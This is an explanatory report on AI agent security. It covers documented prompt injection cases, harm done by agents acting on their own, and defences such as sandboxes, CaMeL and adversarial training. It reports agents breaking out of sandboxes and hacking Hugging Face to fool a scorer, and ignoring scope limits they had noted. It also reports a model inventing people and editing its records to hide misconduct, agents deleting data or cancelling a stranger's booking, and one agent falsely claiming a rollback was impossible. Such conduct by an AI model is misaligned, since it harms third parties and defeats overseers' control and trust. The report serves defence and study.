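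Willison's remark therefore still fits the documented cases. One possible reason no large theft has been documented is that ordinary phishing and stolen passwords work well and cost little, so criminals have had little need for a newer method that succeeds only some of the time. Google makes a similar cost-benefit argument, and expects the balance to shift as agents become more capable and attackers automate their own work. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. A large theft may also have happened without the victim noticing or disclosing it.

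### What public records miss

A large theft could be missing from the catalogues because it was never reported. Kumar and colleagues left financial losses out of their analysis because too few sources included them. They couldn't determine from the sources whether any safeguard worked in 390 of their 487 records, or what access the agent's tools had in any of them. Nobody knows how many agents were running without trouble, so the risk per agent can't be calculated from the number of incidents.

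The catalogues also depend heavily on who chooses to publish. One researcher's website, Embrace the Red, supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, and none of the 75 involved real harm. Security companies have a reason to publicise demonstrations because they sell defences, as Kumar and colleagues disclose their own employer does. A company that has lost customer data to a hijacked agent has a reason to keep quiet, and if it has to report the event, it may describe it as an ordinary data breach.

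Sources even differ on where to draw the line between a demonstration and an attack. A monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, labelled prompt injection findings in Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio an "AI incident" because data had left the systems (*Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, 2026). Kumar and colleagues count harm only if it happened to a real party. Research can also meet that standard. In one demonstration in their registry, the researcher's code ran on the computers of 16 people who had never agreed to take part.

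News reports also introduce errors. When Wang and colleagues compared 253 reported incidents with more detailed sources, they had to correct details in 76, usually a number, a date or the name of a model. Two more conflicted with the detailed sources. One was a story that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show; the broadcaster's investigation blamed the deletion on human error.

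The size of attacks is also hard to judge from the totals, because Kumar and colleagues record each campaign once, whether it had one victim or thousands. Some attacks also go unreported because the victims don't notice them. An employee whose data was stolen through EchoLeak would have seen a useful answer and a broken image, and probably wouldn't have reported anything.

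## Harm agents caused without an attacker

In Wang and colleagues' catalogue, most of the incidents that did real harm had no attacker, so the agent's own conduct can be seen as a main source of risk. According to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), an agent can cause trouble without being malicious, by pursuing a legitimate goal in a way that nobody anticipated.

Agents can cause harm without an attacker through mistakes, shortcuts or deliberate disobedience. An agent makes a mistake when it acts on wrong information or carries out a step badly. It takes a shortcut when it pursues the goal in a way the user would have objected to but didn't rule out. It deliberately disobeys when it acknowledges in its written reasoning that an action is off limits but takes it anyway, even if only to finish the assigned task. Better information can prevent mistakes and clearer instructions can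 prevent shortcuts, but an agent that deliberately disobeys already knows the action is forbidden.

### A deleted database and a gym waiting list

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, an online service whose coding agent writes and runs programs. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant that the agent should change nothing without permission, but it ran a command that deleted the production database, where the app's live records were stored. By Lemkin's account, the database held details of about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then wrongly reported that a rollback couldn't restore the data. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the records.

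Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. The company began automatically separating the database an agent works on from the production database, and started work on a mode that let the agent plan and discuss but not change anything. These are stronger protections than Lemkin's freeze, which was only text in the model's context.

The agent broke an explicit instruction, but it's hard to tell whether it did so deliberately. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". A model can write a plausible explanation regardless of what led it to run the command, so this answer is poor evidence of disobedience or any other cause.

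In the gym case, the agent more clearly took a shortcut. In August 2026 the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported on a man named Andrew who was trying the personal assistant OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude as its model. According to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System*, Andrew works for a company that sells AI products to businesses. He asked the agent to book a popular gym class, and it reserved a place months earlier than the gym allowed. He was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, which moved Andrew to third.

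After an AI agent removed a stranger from a gym waitlist, Andrew asked it to undo the cancellation, but it had no way to add the person back. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the booking software never checked whether a reservation belonged to the person cancelling it. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports advice from Australia's cyber security agency to keep agents to low-risk tasks and have a person approve their actions, but mentions no change by the booking company. The agency treated the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves an objective but in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted.

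Andrew had asked whether something was possible, and the agent tested it on a stranger. A more careful request might have prevented this, but an ownership check in the booking software would have prevented it regardless of how Andrew worded the request. The check would also have protected the gym's members from other people's agents.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious case began with a safety test in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, to decide what safeguards they needed. The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known weakness, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access and turned off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability.

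Agents got past the isolation and reached the internet. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that a research model OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the activity. The publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data, according to OpenAI's August technical report. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset. In an earlier statement, OpenAI (2026) said agents had used four accounts on four other services. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could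 read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI said none of this affected its customers' data.

Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced its credentials, which made the stolen ones useless but couldn't make copied data private again. The company found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

#### Why OpenAI noticed so late

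OpenAI had missed several chances to stop the agents:

- Late May: an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised during training, along with some forbidden internet access.
- June 27: a security alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were using such a board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- July 5: after an outage, OpenAI took the affected system offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed the tests on July 7, and agents had a new message board by the next day.
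- July 16: Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion itself, announced it without knowing whose agents were responsible.
- July 17: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
- July 19 and 20: another alert led OpenAI to its own agents, and then to the connection with Hugging Face. It disclosed its role on July 21.

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face break-in to work out that its agents had done it. The inadequate monitoring that Forlini (2026) blames in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* is only part of the explanation, because in June the monitoring worked and people decided to let the test continue.

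OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But the company reached that conclusion after studying the incident, and an unfamiliar kind of misconduct could be harder to catch. The alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it. OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

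#### What the agents wrote about the attack

An investigation by two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, contradicts early coverage of the attack, such as Fortune's (2026) July report that the AI "didn’t know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the models wrote before acting. Around 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

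Many of these agents had a task they couldn't complete as instructed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce any flag without solving the task, but they concluded from the ExploitGym paper that an automatic scorer would reject flags obtained this way. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had got its flag.

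The instructions allowed agents to exploit only the intended weakness, and agents often wrote that the attack was out of scope. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems, but carried on when a second agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. A few agents refused to take part. None alerted a person, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered doing so.

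Of these cases, this one shows deliberate disobedience most clearly. It wasn't a rebellion, because the agents were still trying to pass the test OpenAI had set and seldom showed interest in hiding from people, as opposed to automatic checks.

The investigators checked only 10 to 30 transcripts to see whether the agents understood that their behaviour was unintended. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to do most of the reading. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and worried that its summaries were too charitable, which would mean the agents' conduct was worse than the report suggests.

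OpenAI calls the July incident an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents. But its investigation found that cheating had become more common during training, because the training sometimes rewarded it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program instead broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward.

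#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym test, locked away the research model and tightened limits on what its sandboxes can reach. It also began requiring monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or in tests. In training, it is rewarding models for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely, and teaching them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

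The changes to training matter because the agents had found weaknesses that OpenAI didn't know about. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### Disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models didn't have to get past any isolation. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding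 with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, left them connected.

Three models were involved, and they behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none of them did it stop for that reason.
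- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks said 2026.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

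Anthropic considers the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their training to act as people intend. That is a fair description of the research model, which stopped when it discovered its mistake. It fits Mythos 5 less well, because that model's mistake gave it a justification for continuing. It fits Opus 4.7 least well. In two of its runs, Opus 4.7 reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, but in the other two it continued without that justification.

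Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It has promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on outside testers, and says it will train Claude not to go to the lengths Mythos 5 did. The European Commission later questioned Anthropic and OpenAI about how they contain their models, according to press reports.

Meta disclosed a similar incident on August 5, saying that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites an unnamed source who said the model changed the other company's internal systems. Irregular told Cyber Daily that the incident involved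 no sandbox escape or sophisticated hacking. Irregular was the tester in both Meta's case and the earlier one, so the two cases are weaker evidence of a general pattern than two unrelated failures would be. Meta has also published too little about what the model wrote to show whether it made a mistake or ignored a limit.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* confirms that agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. It counts 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore took unauthorised action in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, while the five other models took none in a combined 44 runs. These rates are rough, partly because the runs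 weren't independent. One agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it, and when someone objected, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no lasting harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the first of these actions, and stopped everything within about an hour. AISI is now limiting agents' internet access, monitoring tests as they run, and checking that each task has a legitimate solution.

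AISI hadn't told the agents what not to do online, so much of this counts as shortcuts. The false identities and the edited record suggest something worse, since a model has little reason to disguise conduct it treats as acceptable. But AISI can't yet say when the agent's reasoning treated the people it was deceiving as real, and describes the evidence as mixed.

### How much did the test conditions matter?

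Sceptics can fairly object that the testers asked for hacking and had turned off the filters meant to block it. The Hugging Face case seems unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, though the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected one. The victim announced the intrusion before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were behind it, and OpenAI then paused training.

The best evidence for the sceptics' more serious point comes from OpenAI. After the incident, it ran a similar test with the instructions and harness it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than 100-fold. A separate safeguard that uses a second model to review risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. An ordinary customer's agent is therefore much less likely to behave like the ones in July.

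Agents that are less likely to misbehave can still cause harm when a company runs many of them. If a hundredfold reduction had applied evenly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, seven would still have attacked, and one agent was enough to find the credentials that let the others start. OpenAI's figure also comes from its own early experiments on one test.

Turning off the filters also doesn't fully explain what the agents did. The filters block requests for help with hacking, but the agents targeted another company even though ExploitGym's instructions specified which weakness to use. Anthropic's models and the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI tested still had their safety training. The reduced safeguards made it easier for the agents to do harm, but nobody had told them to ignore the limits of the task.

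Replit's agent and Andrew's assistant, by contrast, were doing everyday jobs for ordinary users. The harm was also far smaller. Lemkin lost a database but got it back, and a stranger lost a place in a queue. The evidence from ordinary use mostly shows mistakes and shortcuts, which are common enough to make an agent's own conduct a main source of the harm recorded so far. The good evidence of deliberate disobedience comes from tests, where investigators could read what the agents wrote before acting. Lemkin and Andrew had only the agents' explanations afterwards, so disobedience in ordinary use could easily be taken for a mistake.

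## The case for limiting what an agent can reach

An ownership check in the gym's booking software would have protected the stranger's place on the waiting list no matter what Andrew's agent wrote. Willison, David C and others want similar limits to protect against prompt injection, even when an attacker has fooled the model. They argue that these limits are needed because models can't reliably separate instructions from data.

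### Why prompt injection may have no complete fix

David C makes the case by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. A badly written website looks up a customer by pasting the visitor's input into a command written in SQL, a language for querying databases. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can change the command, and perhaps copy or alter the whole database. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text, so the database treats the text as a value to look up, whatever it contains.

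Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, but a model has no equivalent of the parameterised query. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to prioritise the recruiter's instructions, or scan for known attacks. These measures make an attack less likely to work, but the CV and the instructions still reach the model as one stream of text. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" it.

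Willison's remark that 99% is a failing grade applies to all these measures. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) thinks attackers would have compromised websites almost immediately if the sites had relied on a filter that missed one SQL injection in a hundred. He is also wary of using a second model to screen for attacks, because it too would only catch them with some probability.

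"May never" is a forecast about the current kind of language model, and a better design could prove it wrong. But the case for limits needs only the weaker claim that developers can't yet tell which inputs will fool a model. If so, they should decide beforehand what a fooled model can do. Limits also help when there is no attacker, because an agent without permission to delete records can't delete them by mistake.

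The history of SQL injection is a reason to hurry. Attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites used databases and few were protected, and safe defaults became normal only after a decade of breaches. David C fears that companies are now repeating this with AI. If the argument is right, they are in a worse position than those websites were, because SQL injection had a complete fix.

### Sandboxes, allow-lists and narrow credentials

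The simplest limits work with any model. Suppose Dana asks an agent to turn a supplier's spreadsheet into a chart and save it in a shared folder, and the spreadsheet contains hidden instructions to steal passwords.

1. The agent writes a program to draw the chart, and the harness runs it in a sandbox that holds a copy of the spreadsheet and nothing else of Dana's. If the hidden text has led the model to add a search for passwords, the search finds none.
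2. The program needs to download some charting software. A network allow-list, which is a list of the only internet addresses a program may contact, permits that download and blocks a request to the attacker's server.
3. To save the chart, the agent uses a credential that works only for the shared folder. It can't open Dana's email with it.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) considered an agent that answers questions about a company's database by writing code. They judged that running the code in a sandbox would not make the agent any less useful, although private data could still leak through the answers and charts it produces.

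How well the limits work depends on how they are set, and the most common mistake may be to set them too wide. It's easier to give an agent Dana's own login than to create a credential for one folder. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. A sandbox also can't prevent the misuse of something it allows. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that if a sandbox allows outgoing email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send confidential data in a plausible message.

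Allow-lists have a similar weakness. The attacks on Copilot, Agentforce and Claude Cowork showed that an approved address isn't necessarily safe. Developers can restrict the kind of request as well as the address, and Codex has settings for both. But even a request that only fetches a page can leak data, so someone still has to check what each approved service does with the requests it receives.

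The strongest objection to relying on containment comes from the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox. Sandboxes are meant to hold even when the model is fooled, but not every sandbox does. Still, engineers can find and close the hole in a sandbox, while nobody knows how to fix a model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions.

### The Rule of Two and tasks that need everything

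Avoiding the lethal trifecta also limits what an agent can reach, and Meta's Agents Rule of Two turns it into a rule for developers. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. The rule applies to a session because an injected instruction stays in the context until a new session starts.

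Meta gives an example for each pair:

- A travel assistant reads the web and knows the user's private details. It must therefore ask before booking anything, and it can open only web addresses that came from trusted sources, not ones it has put together itself.
- A research agent reads the web and fills in forms on any site. Its browser starts without the user's logins or private data.
- A coding agent can change a company's internal systems. Its developers filter what it reads according to who wrote it.

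Some tasks need all three properties. Meta says an agent shouldn't do these tasks on its own, and that at the least a person should approve its actions or there should be some other reliable check. Meta also allows an agent to change which properties it has partway through a session. An agent writing a market report could search the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before opening the company's sales figures. This wouldn't work for answering a new customer's email, because the agent has to send the reply after reading both the customer's message and Dana's records.

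Meta admits that the rule fits some popular uses badly, such as background jobs in which stopping for a person's approval is disruptive or ineffective. It hopes that other AI systems will eventually be able to approve those actions, but the check would then depend again on a model that an attacker might fool. David C says more bluntly that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

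### Six designs for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so they ask what narrower agents could do. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs:

| Design | How it works | What an attacker might still do |
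|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little, if every action on the list is safe |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change the content of a planned call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
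| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads untrusted text | Corrupt a result that the planner passes on unseen |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the whole task before the program touches any data | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, such as a database search |

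The map-reduce design suits a task such as finding this month's invoices and emailing them to the accounts department. An ordinary agent might open a file containing instructions to send other documents to an attacker, and follow them. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice, so an attacker who plants a malicious file can at most get that file sent to accounts.

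These designs reduce an agent's usefulness most when its next step depends on what it has just read. For an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect little loss from planning in advance, because the assistant's choice of actions should rarely depend on incoming mail. The database agent loses more, since it can no longer check whether a result answers the question. Coding agents would become much less useful, because their usefulness has come largely from reading error messages and changing course.

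### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute designs and adds a record of where each piece of data came from. The CaMeL paper identifies a flaw in the dual-LLM design, which Willison proposed in 2023. The model that reads untrusted text can't use tools, but an attacker can make it return the wrong email address. The planning model will then send a confidential document there without having seen the attack.

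Suppose Dana asks, "Find the supplier's address in my last email and send a reminder about Friday's call." CaMeL handles a request like this in five steps:

1. A privileged model reads Dana's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of Dana's email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python programming language:

```
msg = get_last_email()
addr = ask_reader("Find the supplier's address", msg)
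send_email(to=addr, body="Reminder: we have a call on Friday.")
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the email. It attaches tags to the email recording its source and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities.
3. A quarantined model with no tools reads the email and returns an address. Because the address came from the email, the interpreter tags it as untrusted too.
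4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy, a rule written in code for that tool. Here the rule permits email only to trusted recipients.
5. If the supplier's address is already on Dana's trusted list, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask Dana to approve it.

An attacker could write "forward the payroll file" in the email, but the program has no step that opens or forwards files, and the model that wrote the program never reads the email. The attacker could instead trick the quarantined model into returning a different address. The program would then try to send the reminder there, and the policy would catch it.

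### What CaMeL costs

The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, travel and messaging, plus attacks planted in the data the agent reads. Tallam and Miller cite a completion rate of 67% for CaMeL from the original research. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, while its own defence completed 59. None of its 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to their set-up, which may explain part of CaMeL's lower completion rate.

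*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) compares five models with and without CaMeL to measure how many tasks the defense itself causes them to fail. On a version of AgentDojo that splits the work among several agents, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Agents using CaMeL also completed fewer ordinary tasks. On AssetOpsBench, a separate set of 112 professional tasks, their completion rate was on average 21.6 percentage points lower than that of undefended agents. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

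Those figures probably understate CaMeL's full effect on performance, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it without any policies and so measured only the effect of planning in advance. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tested the policies on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each three times. With the policies on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as with them off. Some attacks succeeded without the policies, but none did with them. However, a rule that blocks payments to anyone named in an untrusted file also blocks a legitimate request to pay the bill in that file.

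A weaker defence can therefore seem like the better choice. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares defences on newly written attacks, 17.5% of which succeeded against an undefended agent. With CaMeL, 2.5% succeeded and the agent completed 27.5% of its tasks. With another defence, 7.5% succeeded and the agent completed 90%. All of these rates are multiples of 2.5%, so the test may have had as few as 40 cases, in which case the five-point gap in attack success would be two attacks. By Willison's reasoning, 7.5% is still a failing grade. A company might reasonably choose the weaker defence for an agent that can't do much damage, but not for one that makes payments.

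CaMeL also needs people to write and maintain its policies. Tallam and Miller expect organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first credible defence he had seen that didn't just add more AI, but the policies make him nervous. He writes that after two decades in application security, he still hasn't fully worked out Amazon's system for managing cloud permissions.

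The guarantee also has gaps. Garby and colleagues show that a program can reveal whether a bank balance is above some amount without copying the balance anywhere. The program runs or skips a certain step depending on the balance, and when it skips the step, CaMeL doesn't tag the value that the step would have changed. Few ordinary requests would produce a program like this. The example matters mainly because CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking catches every leak.

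### Attempts to recover the lost usefulness in 2026

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori on an interpreter whose security properties they established with a computer-checked proof. Randori completed roughly twice as many of the banking tasks as CaMeL with its policies on, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. Its plan can declare that a particular piece of untrusted data counts as trusted, such as the payment details in a file the user has named, which lets Randori complete some of the blocked tasks. The plan makes that declaration before the agent reads any outside data, so an attacker can't add one.

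Both successful attacks exploited such a declaration. The user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where data came from cannot solve this, because the user did tell the agent to follow the file. The result also covers only 16 tasks in one field, and offers little evidence about work in which the agent has to discover what to do next.

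Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then told a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. A planted instruction in the database ended up in the summary. Each agent ran CaMeL, but the messaging agent treated the coordinator's whole message as a trusted request, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The fix is to send instructions and data separately, much as a parameterised query does. With this change, no attack succeeded in their tests. Task completion fell by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

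CaMeL normally detects a broken rule only when it reaches the forbidden step, by which time it may have done a lot of work. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before any tool runs. If a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network, and the plan leaves that out, the system reports the problem to the planning model so that it can add the missing step. The check can reject some safe plans because it has to allow for every way the plan might run.

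The gap remains widest for agents that work through the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote a complete plan without seeing the screen, including what to do if a pop-up appeared or a click failed. These plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo. Smaller open models improved by up to 19% on the OSWorld benchmark, but the strongest models kept at most 57% of their usual performance.

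The screen agents also remained vulnerable to branch steering, in which an attacker pushes the agent down a path already in its plan. If the plan includes closing any cookie notice, an advertisement can imitate one and lead the agent to a malicious site. CaMeL's policies are little help here, because a rule can restrict who receives an email but can't easily account for what a click will do.

### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

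OpenAI already sells a product with limits of this sort. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode in February as an optional setting for business, education and healthcare plans, and the company began extending it to personal accounts in June. The setting closes routes by which stolen data could leave, rather than trying to recognise attacks. According to Willison, companies have usually fixed their products the same way after researchers demonstrated a theft.

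With the setting on, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request can carry data to an attacker's site. It can't fetch images from the web or download files for analysis, and users can't grant network access to code written in Canvas, its editing workspace. Deep research and agent mode are off.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page describes the setting's limits. An injected instruction can still arrive in an uploaded file or a stored web page and make an answer wrong. The setting doesn't change ChatGPT's memory or restrict Codex's network access. On accounts managed by an organisation, connected apps can keep working, and administrators must decide which to allow. OpenAI advises them not to let ChatGPT make changes through even a trusted app unless they are sure an attacker couldn't see the result. Lockdown Mode doesn't guarantee that data can't leak, and users with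 personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat.

At launch, OpenAI said Lockdown Mode was for "a small set of highly security-conscious users", such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most people didn't need it. In June it described the setting as an option for anyone who wants a more conservative ChatGPT when working with sensitive information. It remains optional, so by default users depend on OpenAI's other protections, including the model's resistance to attack.

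Lockdown Mode shows that a company can enforce firm limits in a mass-market product, but it does this partly by disabling agent mode. Dana could turn on Lockdown Mode to ask questions about an uploaded payroll file, but would have to turn it off before using agent mode to reschedule a call.

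## The case for training agents to resist attacks

AI companies would rather make agents safe enough to leave on than switch them off, as Lockdown Mode does, so they combine several imperfect defences. They train the model to ignore planted instructions, screen what it reads, check what it is about to do, and attack their own products to find weaknesses before criminals do. No single defence has to stop every attack, as long as the remaining risk is small enough for the agent to be worth using.

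OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) makes this argument for the agent in its browser. OpenAI concedes that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", and compares it to online scams. It wants people to trust an agent with their browser as they would trust a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". Companies let their staff read email even though such a colleague can still fall for a scam. David C and Willison also doubt that a complete fix exists. The disagreement is over how much access to give a model that resists most but not all attacks.

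### How the defences work together

Suppose Dana asks a browser agent to draft replies to the morning's email, and hidden text in one message tells it to forward the payroll file. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes three defences in the company's browser extension that could stop this:

1. A probe, which is a detector trained to spot injections, scans the message. If it finds a likely attack, the model gets a warning to treat the content with suspicion and to check with Dana if necessary.
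2. The model reads the message. Its training has made it less likely to follow instructions that didn't come from Dana.
3. If the model tries to forward the file anyway, a classifier compares that action with Dana's request. Forwarding a payroll file isn't part of drafting replies, so the classifier should block it.

If each of the three defences let through 10% of attacks and they failed independently, only one attack in 1,000 would succeed. But they may well fail on the same attacks. An injection worded like a routine request from a colleague could get past the probe, the model and the classifier for the same reason, and the second and third defences would then add little protection.

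Anthropic uses reinforcement learning for this training. It puts injections into simulated web pages and rewards the model for identifying them and refusing to comply, including when they are designed to look official or urgent. The examples come from automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. Whenever a new attack works on a current model, Anthropic adds it to a library for training later models and detectors. Some examples come from public competitions run by the security company Gray Swan, which gives AI companies the attacks that worked on their own models but withholds some of its data so that they can't train on the whole test.

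OpenAI went further and trained a language model to invent attacks on the Atlas agent. The attacking model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which shows how the agent would reason and respond. It then revises the draft and tests it again, several times, before producing a final version. OpenAI hopes that access to the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't see, will help it find weaknesses before they do.

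In one attack found this way, a malicious email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the resignation letter. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the latest attacks and had released it to all Atlas users by December 22, 2025. However, OpenAI did not publish attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much safer Atlas became.

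### What Anthropic's success rates measure

Published figures for agents are rare. Staufer and colleagues found safety evaluations of the agent itself, as opposed to the underlying model, for only four of the 30 products they surveyed. In June 2026 VentureBeat reviewed the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and found they differed too much to compare quickly.

Anthropic has published success rates for its browser agent since the pilot in August 2025, but it has changed the test along the way:

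| Test | What counts as one attempt | Model | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | A test case, from a set of 123 | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | An attack that the model encountered | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026, stronger attacks | An attack that reached the model | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (2025 safeguards) |
| 2026, stronger attacks | An attack that reached the model | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

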